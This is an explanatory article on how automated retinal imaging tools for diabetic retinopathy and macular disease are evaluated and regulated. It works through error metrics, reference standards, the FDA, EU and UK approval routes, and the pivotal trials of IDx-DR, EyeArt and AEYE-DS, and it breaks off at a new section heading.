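# Automated retinal imaging tools in the clinic: validation before use, known failures and expert review

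## Retinal images, the software that reads them and how its errors are counted

The retina is the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. A camera or scanner can record it through the pupil in seconds, and several common causes of blindness leave marks on it before the patient notices any loss of sight. Automated retinal imaging tools are programs that analyse these pictures. Some indicate whether a person should see an eye specialist. Others measure a feature, such as a pocket of fluid, to help a doctor who already knows the diagnosis decide on treatment. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) counted 36 such tools that regulators had authorised in the European Union, Australia or the United States. Two of them have run in the national diabetic screening services of Scotland and Portugal for more than a decade.

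### The diseases and the pictures

Most of the authorised tools look for diabetic retinopathy (DR), the damage that diabetes does to the retina's small blood vessels. The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) describes its course, which begins with microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Bleeding follows, and parts of the retina lose their blood supply. New vessels may then grow in response, which marks the proliferative stage. At any point, vessels can leak fluid into the macula, the central part of the retina that serves detailed vision, causing swelling called diabetic macular oedema (DME).

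People with sight-threatening disease may have no symptoms, yet laser treatment and injections of drugs that block vessel growth (anti-VEGF drugs) can prevent much of the vision loss, which is the case for screening people who feel well. England launched a national screening programme in 2003, and by 2009–10 DR was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among its working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades, according to a 2026 overview in Retinal Physician. The same overview puts the number of people living with diabetes in 2024 at 589 million. Estimates of how many of them have DR vary with the population and the criteria. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy and Current Treatment Approaches* (2026) gives a usual range of 30–40%, but also a global prevalence of 22.27%, with 6.17% having vision-threatening DR and 4.07% having clinically significant macular oedema.

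Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) is a deterioration of the macula that takes away central vision. *Global burden of vision impairment due to age-related macular degeneration* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AMD impaired the sight of 8.06 million people in 2021 and projected about 21.3 million for 2050. In the "wet" form, abnormal vessels leak fluid into or beneath the retina, and doctors give repeated anti-VEGF injections to dry the retina. In geographic atrophy, a late form of the "dry" disease, patches of retina die.

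A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the retina taken through the pupil. Screening in England takes two per eye, each covering 45 degrees, after drops have widened the pupil. Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages appear as red dots and blots, and the fatty residue of leaked fluid appears as yellow specks called hard exudates. According to the American Diabetes Association, high-quality photographs reveal most clinically significant DR, though they do not replace a full eye examination. Their main weakness is that a single flat picture does not show whether the macula has thickened, so graders infer DME from exudates near its centre. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) used this method when building a DR classifier at Google. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* lists it as a key limitation, because a proper diagnosis of DME generally needs stereoscopic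 photographs or a scan.

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) images the retina in depth. The scanner sends near-infrared light into the eye and compares the returning light with a reference beam. The delay between them shows how deep each reflection arose. Each beam position gives one column of depth measurements. A sweep of the beam gives a cross-section, or B-scan, and a stack of B-scans makes a volume. OCT shows the layers of the retina separately, and fluid appears as dark space within the retina (intraretinal fluid) or beneath it (subretinal fluid). Doctors therefore use OCT to find DME and wet AMD and to judge whether an injection has worked.

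Ordinary OCT shows capillaries poorly because they reflect light much as the surrounding tissue does. OCT angiography (OCTA) instead detects the movement of blood through them, as Hormel, Huang and Jia (2025) explain in *Advances in OCT Angiography*. The machine scans the same line several times in quick succession and computes what changed between scans. Still tissue looks the same each time, while moving blood cells alter the signal, so the differences produce a map of blood flow without injected dye. In DR, the feature of interest is often the nonperfusion area, a patch without detectable blood flow. Such a patch may still contain slow-moving blood, because flow below a certain speed produces no signal. Eye movements also register as change, and vessel shadows and image noise can imitate or hide disease in both OCT and OCTA.

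### Classifiers, segmentation tools and who reads the image

Of the 36 tools that Ong and colleagues found, 29 analysed fundus photographs and seven analysed OCT scans. None analysed OCTA scans, although the review excluded software built into imaging machines.

Nearly all the tools that look for eye disease in photographs are classifiers, which take in a whole image, or all of one patient's images, and return a category. Most often, the category is whether to refer the patient. That decision is based on a severity scale, usually the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which runs from no DR through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* (2026) notes that clinical trials more often use a finer scale of 15 steps. "Referable DR" commonly means moderate or worse, but the cut-off varies. Several tools on Ong and colleagues'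 list also count DME as a positive result, and others report any DR at all, so two products with the same headline accuracy may differ in what they count as positive. At least 21 of the 36 tools also check image quality and can return "unreadable" instead of a grade.

The seven OCT tools work by segmentation, assigning every pixel of every B-scan to a class such as subretinal fluid, a retinal layer or background. The number of pixels in a class, multiplied by their physical size, gives an area or a volume that a doctor can compare with the figure from the last visit. One product measures fluid in wet AMD this way, and another measures geographic atrophy. A segmentation tool can make errors that a classifier cannot, such as finding the right amount of fluid in the wrong place, or tracing a large pool well but missing a small one beside it.

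Software can also be classified by how its output is used, whatever form that output takes. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the code set used to bill for medical procedures in the United States, and its editorial panel accepted revised definitions for software in May 2026. Under the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, assistive software supplies clinically relevant data that a clinician must interpret, while "augmentative" software also derives something new, such as a score or an index. Both are assistive in the ordinary sense that a clinician reads the output together with the image and draws the conclusion. A typical example is lesion marking of the kind described in *AI in Diabetic Retinopathy and DME*, in which an algorithm highlights microaneurysms that the eye might miss.

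The review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) describes such marking as support for the ophthalmologist's own decision.

An autonomous tool produces a result that takes effect without a clinician reading the image. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first such tool authorised in the US. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) explains that no physician reviews the photographs at the point of care, and that the output sends a patient to a specialist but does not settle the final diagnosis. A tool can read images autonomously and still leave treatment decisions to a physician. At the lowest of the American Medical Association's three autonomous levels, a physician still accepts or rejects the recommendation, while at the highest the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes.

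### Counting the errors

To score a classifier, researchers compare its answers with a reference standard, the judgement of disease that they treat as correct. Each answer then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a diseased person whom the software flags, and a false negative (FN) is a diseased person whom it misses. A true negative (TN) is a person without the disease whom it passes, and a false positive (FP) is a false alarm. Three measures follow:

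- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased people whom the software flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the disease whom it passes.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.

Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 10% have the disease, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 people without the disease, so half of its 180 alarms are false. The 10% is realistic, since 12.2% of people in English screening have referable diabetic retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician.

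The balance worsens when the same software is used to detect a rarer disease. About 4% of people with diabetes worldwide have clinically significant macular oedema, and about 1% of the images on which Krause and colleagues tested their classifier showed proliferative DR.

| Diseased, per 1,000 people | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
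| 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 36 | 96 | 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 92% |

As prevalence falls, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost everyone in every row is free of the disease, but the number of true alarms drops. With prevalence p, the positive predictive value equals (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)). A negative result also becomes more reassuring, since 10 of the 820 people whom the software passes in the first row have the disease, against 1 of 892 in the last. The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they may vary between real clinics, since a population with less disease often has milder disease that is harder to detect.

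Krause and colleagues published counts that allow the same calculation for real images. Of 1,813 readable photographs, 210 showed moderate or worse DR. The classifier flagged 204 of these, which gives a sensitivity of 97.1%. It also flagged 123 of the other 1,603, which gives a specificity of 92.3%. About 62% of the photographs it flagged therefore had moderate or worse DR. Of the 123 it flagged wrongly, 75 showed mild DR, one grade below the cut-off, and 48 showed no DR.

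These figures apply at one operating threshold. A classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1, and it reports disease when the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises the plot as one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but the software runs at one threshold in the clinic, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the manufacturer has set that threshold well.

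Evaluating segmentation requires a measure of overlap. If A is the set of pixels the software marks as fluid and B is the set an expert marks, the Dice coefficient is 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where |A ∩ B| is the number of pixels both marked. The coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the software marks 120 pixels, the expert marks 100 and they share 88, it is 176 / 220, or 0.80. Large features dominate the score. Software that traces a pool of 1,000 pixels perfectly but misses a separate pocket of 20 still scores 0.99, even if the pocket is new fluid that would have changed the treatment.

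### The graders behind the score

Most of the authorised tools use neural networks, which learn from images that people have already graded. A network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer feeds it a photograph with a known grade, compares the network's confidence in each severity level with that grade, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. Krause and colleagues trained a network this way on more than 1.6 million photographs from 238,610 people. They used a separate set of 3,737 images to choose settings such as image resolution, and kept another set for the final test. The network learns whatever patterns best predict the graders' labels, without a programmed definition of a microaneurysm. Those patterns can include the graders' habits and mistakes.

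The grades in the test set matter just as much, because they determine what counts as an error. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade the test images alone and then discuss every disagreement to reach a consensus. Measured against that consensus, which they had helped to form, the individual specialists had detected only 74% to 82% of the images with moderate or worse DR, and their majority vote had detected 88%. If the majority vote were the reference standard, software that correctly flagged one of the remaining 12% would be marked as raising a false alarm. The choice of reference standard can also raise a model's score. One version had an AUC of 0.978 against the majority vote and 0.960 against the consensus on the same images. The final version reached 0.986 against both, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

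Ong and colleagues examined 167 datasets that researchers had used to measure diagnostic accuracy. One grader had labelled 17% of them, two graders 26% and three or more 25%, with the number unstated for the rest. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study from Liberia, two optometrists graded independently and a senior retina specialist ruled on cases where they disagreed, so a mistake they both made would go uncorrected. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a more demanding design, in which three reading-centre experts graded wide-field photographs together with OCT scans, on scales with a known relationship to later loss of sight.

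OCT can show retinal swelling that photographs miss. Graders who have only the photographs the software analyses cannot count its failure to detect that swelling as an error. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) acknowledges this limit. A single ophthalmologist graded two-field photographs without OCT, and "referable" in its results covers moderate or worse DR but excludes disease of the macula.

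## What must be shown before a tool may be sold

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as eye charts, only have to meet general rules on matters like labelling. Class III devices face the fullest review. Class II devices fall between the two, and the FDA can set extra requirements, called special controls, for each type.

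Most class II devices reach the market by comparison with a similar one already on sale. When the Iowa company IDx applied in January 2018 to sell IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, there was no similar device to compare it with. IDx therefore used the De Novo route, in which FDA judges a new type of device on its own evidence and, if it grants the request, creates a category that later products can join. FDA granted the request on 11 April 2018, according to *IDx-DR*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the agency's decision summary. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that FDA had also given the software "breakthrough device" status.

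Health care providers may use IDx-DR only to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy (DR) in adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of DR, and only with photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. "More than mild" means moderate or worse DR, diabetic macular edema, or both.

### The special controls

FDA created the category "retinal diagnostic software device" in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, lists six special controls for these devices.

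The first covers the software. The manufacturer must carry out a hazard analysis of what could go wrong, how badly it could harm a patient and what prevents it. It must then test the software against that analysis. It must also describe the algorithm fully and state how camera hardware affects performance. Finally, it needs safeguards against a failed component producing a wrong report, and a plan for security flaws.

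Clinical testing comes second. The manufacturer must test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values, each with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. A manufacturer that counts a patient's two eyes as two results cannot assume that they are independent, because disease in one eye makes disease in the other more likely. Ignoring that link makes the interval too narrow.

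The clinical data must also show how much the output varies with the operator and the camera. In a side study, IDx photographed 24 people ten times each, using three operators and two cameras of the same model. Only one of the 235 usable image sets produced a different result from the same person's other sets.

Under the third and fourth controls, the manufacturer must supply a training programme for camera operators and test whether it works. The fifth requires a protocol that defines what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the sixth, the label must summarise the clinical results, including who took part and where, and explain how to take good photographs. It must also warn that the software does not screen for other diseases, that it gives only a screening diagnosis, and that the patient needs follow-up care.

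None of the six sets a minimum accuracy. Manufacturers propose performance goals for their own trials, so the goals for IDx-DR and its later competitors differ.

FDA's summary lists three risks: false positives, false negatives and operators who fail to take adequate photographs. FDA considers false negatives the main danger but judges the risk low, partly because DR progresses slowly and a later screening could catch a missed case. That argument depends on patients coming back for later screening. When the agency announced the decision, FDA official Malvina Eydelman said about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Screening in primary care is meant to reach those people, but they may also be the least likely to return for a second test.

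### Clearance by comparison

Later products use the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer chooses a legally marketed device as the "predicate" and must show that the new product is substantially equivalent to it. This means that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The special controls still apply, so a new DR classifier normally needs its own clinical data.

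Medical AI devices usually reach the US market through FDA's 510(k) route. In the second quarter of 2026, 84 of the 86 AI devices that FDA authorised came through 510(k), according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

EyeArt, made by the Californian company Eyenuk, was the first to follow IDx-DR, in August 2020. According to the comparison in Innolitics' copy of the EyeArt summary, EyeArt uses a different algorithm and Canon cameras, reports on each eye instead of each patient, and has a second output for vision-threatening DR (severe or proliferative DR, or DME). FDA accepted that none of these differences altered the intended use, given Eyenuk's trial results.

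A manufacturer can also use its own earlier product as the predicate. Innolitics notes that, for the version of IDx-DR that FDA cleared in 2021, the company stated that its changes did not affect clinical performance and referred to the original trial. That version then served as the predicate for iPredict-DR, which FDA (2026) cleared on 2 July 2026 for use with the iCare DRSPlus camera. iPredict-DR was therefore compared with a product supported by IDx's trial of patients recruited in 2017, although iHealthScreen, which makes iPredict-DR, also had to supply its own clinical data.

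By then the FDA had issued eight authorisations in this category, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. They cover four product families: IDx-DR, EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR.

### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which IDx enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices across the United States between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The trial excluded anyone who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or who had had retinal surgery, retinal laser treatment or eye injections. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software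 beforehand and kept the company from accessing the results.

A certified photographer then used a different camera to take a second set of images of each participant: four pairs of wide-field stereoscopic photographs per eye and an OCT scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, the fine-grained scale common in clinical trials, and the majority grade counted. A participant had more than mild DR if the worse eye reached ETDRS level 35 or showed DME. The main analysis used DME visible in the stereoscopic photographs, and a secondary one added DME found by OCT.

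This was a much harder test than comparing the software with graders who used the same photographs. The reference images covered more than twice as much retina and could show swelling that isn't visible in a flat picture. The software's sensitivity was 87% in the trial, whereas an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset whose graders had only the images given to the software. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the richer reference images, the less skilled photography in the practices and the less selective recruitment.

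Partway through, the trial began to seek out people with poor blood sugar control, who are more likely to have DR. The protocol had provided for this practice, called enrichment. Enrichment supplied 319 of the 819 participants in the final analysis and 101 of the 198 with more than mild DR. This gave a better estimate of sensitivity but made the group sicker than an ordinary clinic's patients. Of the people recruited through enrichment, 32% had more than mild DR, compared with 19% of the others. The trial's positive predictive value of 72.7% is therefore higher than the software would achieve in clinics where DR is less common.

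Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The study's designers had assumed those figures when calculating how many patients they needed. The formal test was whether the results ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which they did comfortably. The results did not rule out a sensitivity below 85%, since the confidence interval goes down to about 82%.

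FDA's summary leads with 87.4% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity, while the journal paper leads with 87.2% and 90.7%. Both pairs of figures come from the same patients, and each document includes both.

| | Direct count (95% interval) | Regression estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 = 87.4% (81.9–92.9%) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 = 89.5% (86.9–93.1%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

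The second pair comes from logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. For sensitivity, the model included no patient characteristics and used an adjustment called Firth's correction. In a model this simple, the correction is equivalent to adding half a patient to the detected cases and half to the missed ones, so the estimate becomes 173.5 / 199, or 87.2%.

Of the 621 people without the target disease, 218 had joined through enrichment, and the trial's designers expected them to be harder to classify correctly. The designers therefore used the regression model to estimate specificity for people recruited without enrichment. That estimate, 90.7%, is more relevant to an ordinary primary care population, while 89.5% describes the people in the trial. The published figures imply that the software gave a correct negative result to about 91% of the people recruited without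 enrichment and about 87% of the enriched group. In its summary, FDA calls both regression figures "enrichment corrected", but according to Abràmoff and colleagues the plan included no such correction for sensitivity.

**Patients left out.** Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all procedures and 819 entered the accuracy calculation. Of the 73 who completed the procedures but were left out, 40 had no complete grade from the reading centre and 33 had no usable result from the software. (FDA's summary also gives the split as 35 and 38 in one passage.) Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the reading centre had contradicted the software on all 40 ungraded people. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7–84.2%, still above the formal minimum of 75%.

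The people left out differed systematically from those analysed. Nearly half had a cloudy lens or a lens that could not be assessed, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out and 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a standard comparison of those two proportions shows a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Their finding that accuracy did not vary by race applies only to people for whom both the software and the reading centre produced a result.

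**Severe disease and DME.** The software flagged all 16 people with proliferative DR and 37 of the 38 with vision-threatening disease visible in photographs. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. The reading centre had recognised it from photographs in only six of them, but the software flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because they had other signs of DR. Sensitivity was 85.9% when disease found by OCT was also counted.

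At a sensitivity of 87%, about one in eight affected people still receives a falsely reassuring result. Abràmoff and colleagues compare this sensitivity with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining eyes directly, detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the ETDRS standard. Those studies had different patients and designs, so they give only a rough idea of how well ophthalmologists detect the disease and cannot show that the software is better.

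### The EyeArt trial

Eyenuk began its trial before FDA authorised IDx-DR and narrowed the study group afterwards to match the intended use. Of the 942 people who consented, 655 remained. The company removed 122 from specialist retina clinics, 96 with a recorded history of DR, 24 who were too young, 27 who did not meet the original entry criteria and 18 who did not finish. The first two exclusions make the result more relevant to primary care, because people in retina clinics tend to have advanced disease that is easy to detect.

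The same Wisconsin centre provided the reference standard. Two graders assessed each set of stereoscopic photographs, and a third, more experienced grader settled significant disagreements. Eyenuk's reference definition left out swelling visible only on OCT, because it did not use those scans.

The company reported results for four groups, divided by type of clinic and by whether recruitment was sequential or enriched. In the enriched primary care group, EyeArt flagged 92 of 99 eyes with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly gave a negative result for 457 of 534 eyes without it. That group had the lowest sensitivity of the four, 92.9%, and the highest was 100%. Specificity lay between 85.2% and 92.0%.

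The 100% figure comes from 11 eyes, and its confidence interval extends down to 74%. Those eyes came from a group of only 45 patients recruited consecutively at primary care practices, the group closest to everyday screening. For vision-threatening disease, all four groups together included only 41 affected eyes with a usable result, and EyeArt flagged 38 of them.

Results per eye are not directly comparable with results per patient. A patient with disease in both eyes is referred if the software detects it in either one, so sensitivity can be higher per patient than per eye. The false positive rate can also be higher per patient, because a false positive in either eye sends a healthy person to a specialist.

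EyeArt's results also varied more between operators than IDx-DR's had. When three operators photographed the same eyes, EyeArt gave the same answer on whether an eye had more than mild DR for 90.3% of them. For the rest, the result depended partly on who took the photographs. The two companies' repeatability studies counted different units, so their figures cannot be used to rank the products. However, a single accuracy figure can hide variation between operators.

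### The AEYE-DS trials

AEYE Health designed AEYE-DS to work from one photograph per eye, centred on the macula. The tool's first trial enrolled 531 people at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel between October 2020 and November 2021. Operators with no experience of eye photography used the same model of Topcon camera as in the IDx-DR trial. The reference standard was similar to that trial's, with wide-field stereoscopic photographs and OCT. AEYE Health did not enrich the sample, so only 57 of the 462 people in the accuracy calculation had more than mild DR.

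The company had set stricter targets than IDx, requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. Innolitics' copy of the clearance summary reports that AEYE-DS flagged 53 of the 57 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 93.0% with a lower limit of 83.3%. It gave a negative result for 370 of the 405 people without the disease, a specificity of 91.4% with a lower limit of 88.2%. If it had missed one more patient, the lower limit for sensitivity would have been about 81%, and the trial would have failed to meet its goal.

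A secondary analysis used two photographs per eye. Sensitivity rose to 94.7%, but specificity fell to 88.6%, and its lower limit of 85.2% missed the goal. The FDA cleared both the single-photograph and two-photograph options. AEYE Health argued that the lower specificity would lead only to some unnecessary eye examinations, and that most clinics would choose the quicker single-photograph option.

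The company then tested the software with the Optomed Aurora, a handheld camera that is easier to move and to fit into a small clinic. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. In one, 317 people from the first trial also had photographs taken with the Aurora. The other screened 365 new people at five US sites in 2023. Based on these studies, FDA added the Aurora to the permitted cameras in April 2024.

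| Trial | With disease | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, direct count | 198 people | 87.4% (81.9–92.9%) | 89.5% (86.9–93.1%) |
| EyeArt, primary care, in sequence | 11 eyes | 100% (74.1–100%) | 92.0% (85.1–97.5%) |
| EyeArt, primary care, enrichment allowed | 99 eyes | 92.9% (87.1–97.5%) | 85.6% (82.2–89.1%) |
| EyeArt, eye clinics, in sequence | 39 eyes | 94.9% (86.4–100%) | 86.7% (82.1–90.7%) |
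| EyeArt, eye clinics, enrichment allowed | 29 eyes | 96.6% (87.5–100%) | 85.2% (78.1–91.5%) |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop camera, one photograph per eye | 57 people | 93.0% (83.3–97.2%) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, patients from first trial | about 37 people | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, new patients | about 40 people | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

The number of diseased people in each of the two handheld studies can be calculated from the published percentages. These numbers are small enough that the lower limits for sensitivity, 79% and 80%, fall below the 82% that the tabletop trial had to exceed. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say the handheld results exceeded the goals, but they compare the goals with the central estimates rather than the lower limits. Their total of "over 1,200 patients" counts 317 people twice because those people were in both of the first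 two studies, so about 900 different people took part.

The same paper, most of whose authors work for AEYE Health, presents AEYE-DS as more sensitive than IDx-DR. Its central estimates are higher, but the intervals overlap widely and the two products were tested on different patients. Only a comparison on the same patients could show which is more sensitive.

### What OCT measurement tools must show

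The main question for a tool that measures fluid is how close its measurement is to the correct volume. Researchers score overlap with the Dice coefficient and also compare the software's volumes with those from outlines that experts draw by hand. The average difference shows whether the software tends to measure too much or too little, and the spread of the differences shows how far off a single patient's result may be. If the software measures 5 nanolitres more than the experts on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 nanolitres, about 95% of results should lie between 34 nanolitres below the experts' figure and 44 above it.

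Repeatability matters more here than for a screening test, because doctors use OCT measurements to follow change. A tool can agree well with experts on average and still vary too much between scans to show whether an injection worked. To measure repeatability, an operator scans the same eye twice within minutes, when the amount of fluid cannot have changed. If repeated measurements of one eye have a standard deviation of 10 nanolitres, the difference between measurements at two visits has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14. A change must then exceed about 28 nanolitres (1.96 × 14) before a doctor can be reasonably confident that it is real.

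Manufacturers also need results for small pockets of fluid as well as large ones, and for each scanner model, since resolution and noise differ between models. If the tool reports whether fluid is present, they also need to measure its sensitivity and specificity for a stated minimum pocket size.

In the United States, software that measures structures for a clinician to interpret commonly falls under the general category for image management and processing (21 CFR 892.2050). Because the clinician reads the scan as well as the number, the manufacturer may be able to show that the measurements are accurate without running a large trial in primary care. This requires less evidence, but it relies on the clinician to notice a bad measurement.

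Innolitics' *21 CFR 886.1600* describes a separate category for home monitoring: prescription devices that patients use to scan their own eyes between appointments, with software that analyses the images. The first, from Notal Vision, shows dark spaces within and beneath the retina. Its indication calls them "hypo-reflective spaces" rather than "fluid", which describes what the scan records and leaves the diagnosis to the physician. Such a device has to work when patients use it, and many of them are older people with damaged central vision. Testing it on scans taken by trained technicians would not show that it does.

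### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has applied since 26 May 2021. The manufacturer compiles the evidence. For all but the lowest-risk products, a notified body (a private or public organisation designated by a member state) checks it. The manufacturer can then apply the CE mark and sell throughout the EU, without approval from a central agency like FDA.

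Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is in risk class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must therefore assess any tool that can miss sight-threatening disease, and the manufacturer must justify why the tool does not belong in a higher class.

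The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. EU guidance on medical software divides this into three parts:

- a valid link between the output and the disease;
- technical performance, meaning that the software reliably produces the output it should;
- clinical performance, meaning that the output is accurate in the intended patients and setting.

The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require a prospective trial of every such tool. Existing data may be enough if the manufacturer can justify relying on them. Outsiders often cannot judge that justification, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A class IIa or IIb classifier may have no European equivalent of the FDA summaries that contain the trial results above.

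Some products are still on sale under the older and looser Medical Devices Directive. Manufacturers that applied for certification under the new regulation by May 2024 and met the other conditions may keep selling class IIa and most class IIb products until 31 December 2028. The same date applies to software that manufacturers could certify themselves under the directive but that now needs a notified body. This permission ends early if the manufacturer significantly changes the product's design or intended purpose. A CE mark in December 2026 therefore does not prove that a notified body has examined the software under the current rules.

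The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds a second set of requirements. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, which is the case for most retinal tools. Their manufacturers will have to show that training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep automatic logs, and demonstrate accuracy, robustness and security. They must also design the product so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and override it. Overseers must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, but the Act does not require a clinician to read every image. The notified body is to check these requirements together with those of the Medical Device Regulation.

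These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and many of its provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, but its original text set 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028, as part of the Digital Omnibus. In December 2025 it also proposed revising the medical device rules so that most high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to such devices. Under either timetable, a manufacturer that launches a retinal tool in December 2026 relies on evidence compiled for the Medical Device Regulation.

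### The United Kingdom

Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Manufacturers must register their products with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and apply either the British UKCA mark or, for now, a CE mark. Under amendments from 2023, Great Britain accepts devices with a CE mark under the current EU regulation until 30 June 2030. It accepts those that rely on the old Medical Devices Directive until their certificate expires or until 30 June 2028, whichever comes first. The MHRA said in 2025 that it would consult on accepting CE marks indefinitely. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

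The British classification rules date from before modern diagnostic software, and some products that need a notified body in the EU can fall into class I in Great Britain. The manufacturer of a class I product declares that the product meets the requirements, and no outside body reviews the clinical evidence. Manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor products after sale since 16 June 2025, but Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

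Even when a tool may be sold, the health service decides separately whether to use it in a national screening programme, and can demand evidence beyond what the law on devices requires.

### What authorisation leaves open

The largest gap in the trials is the evidence on rare, severe disease. IDx-DR flagged all 16 people with proliferative DR, but that result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 21%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 72 cases with no misses. At the IDx-DR trial's rate of proliferative DR, that means analysing about 3,700 people, more than four times as many as the trial did. EyeArt missed three of 41 eyes with vision-threatening disease, which shows that a tool can miss severe disease, and the small sample leaves similar uncertainty about how often.

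A tool's accuracy with other cameras is also unknown until someone measures it, and FDA names the permitted camera models for each product. AEYE-DS performed about as well with a handheld camera as with a tabletop one, but IDx-DR was less accurate in LumineticsGo, a later version for the handheld RetinaVue 700. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera supplies one image per eye, with lower contrast and less of the retina in view. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, writing about a competitor, give LumineticsGo's sensitivity as 81% and its specificity as 82%. The patients differed as well as the cameras, so the camera may not explain the whole drop from the original IDx-DR trial, but a clinic cannot assume that accuracy will be the same with a different camera.

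The trials also provide little evidence about people outside their entry criteria, such as those with symptoms or with DR that a doctor has already diagnosed, some of whom will still be screened in a busy practice. The trials measured agreement with expert graders on a single day, in clinics that knew they were taking part in a trial, and did not follow patients afterwards to see whether they reached a specialist or kept their sight. Independent tests are needed to show how the same products perform on routine patients, but none of these rules requires a manufacturer to commission such tests before the first sale.

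## Independent tests on routine screening patients

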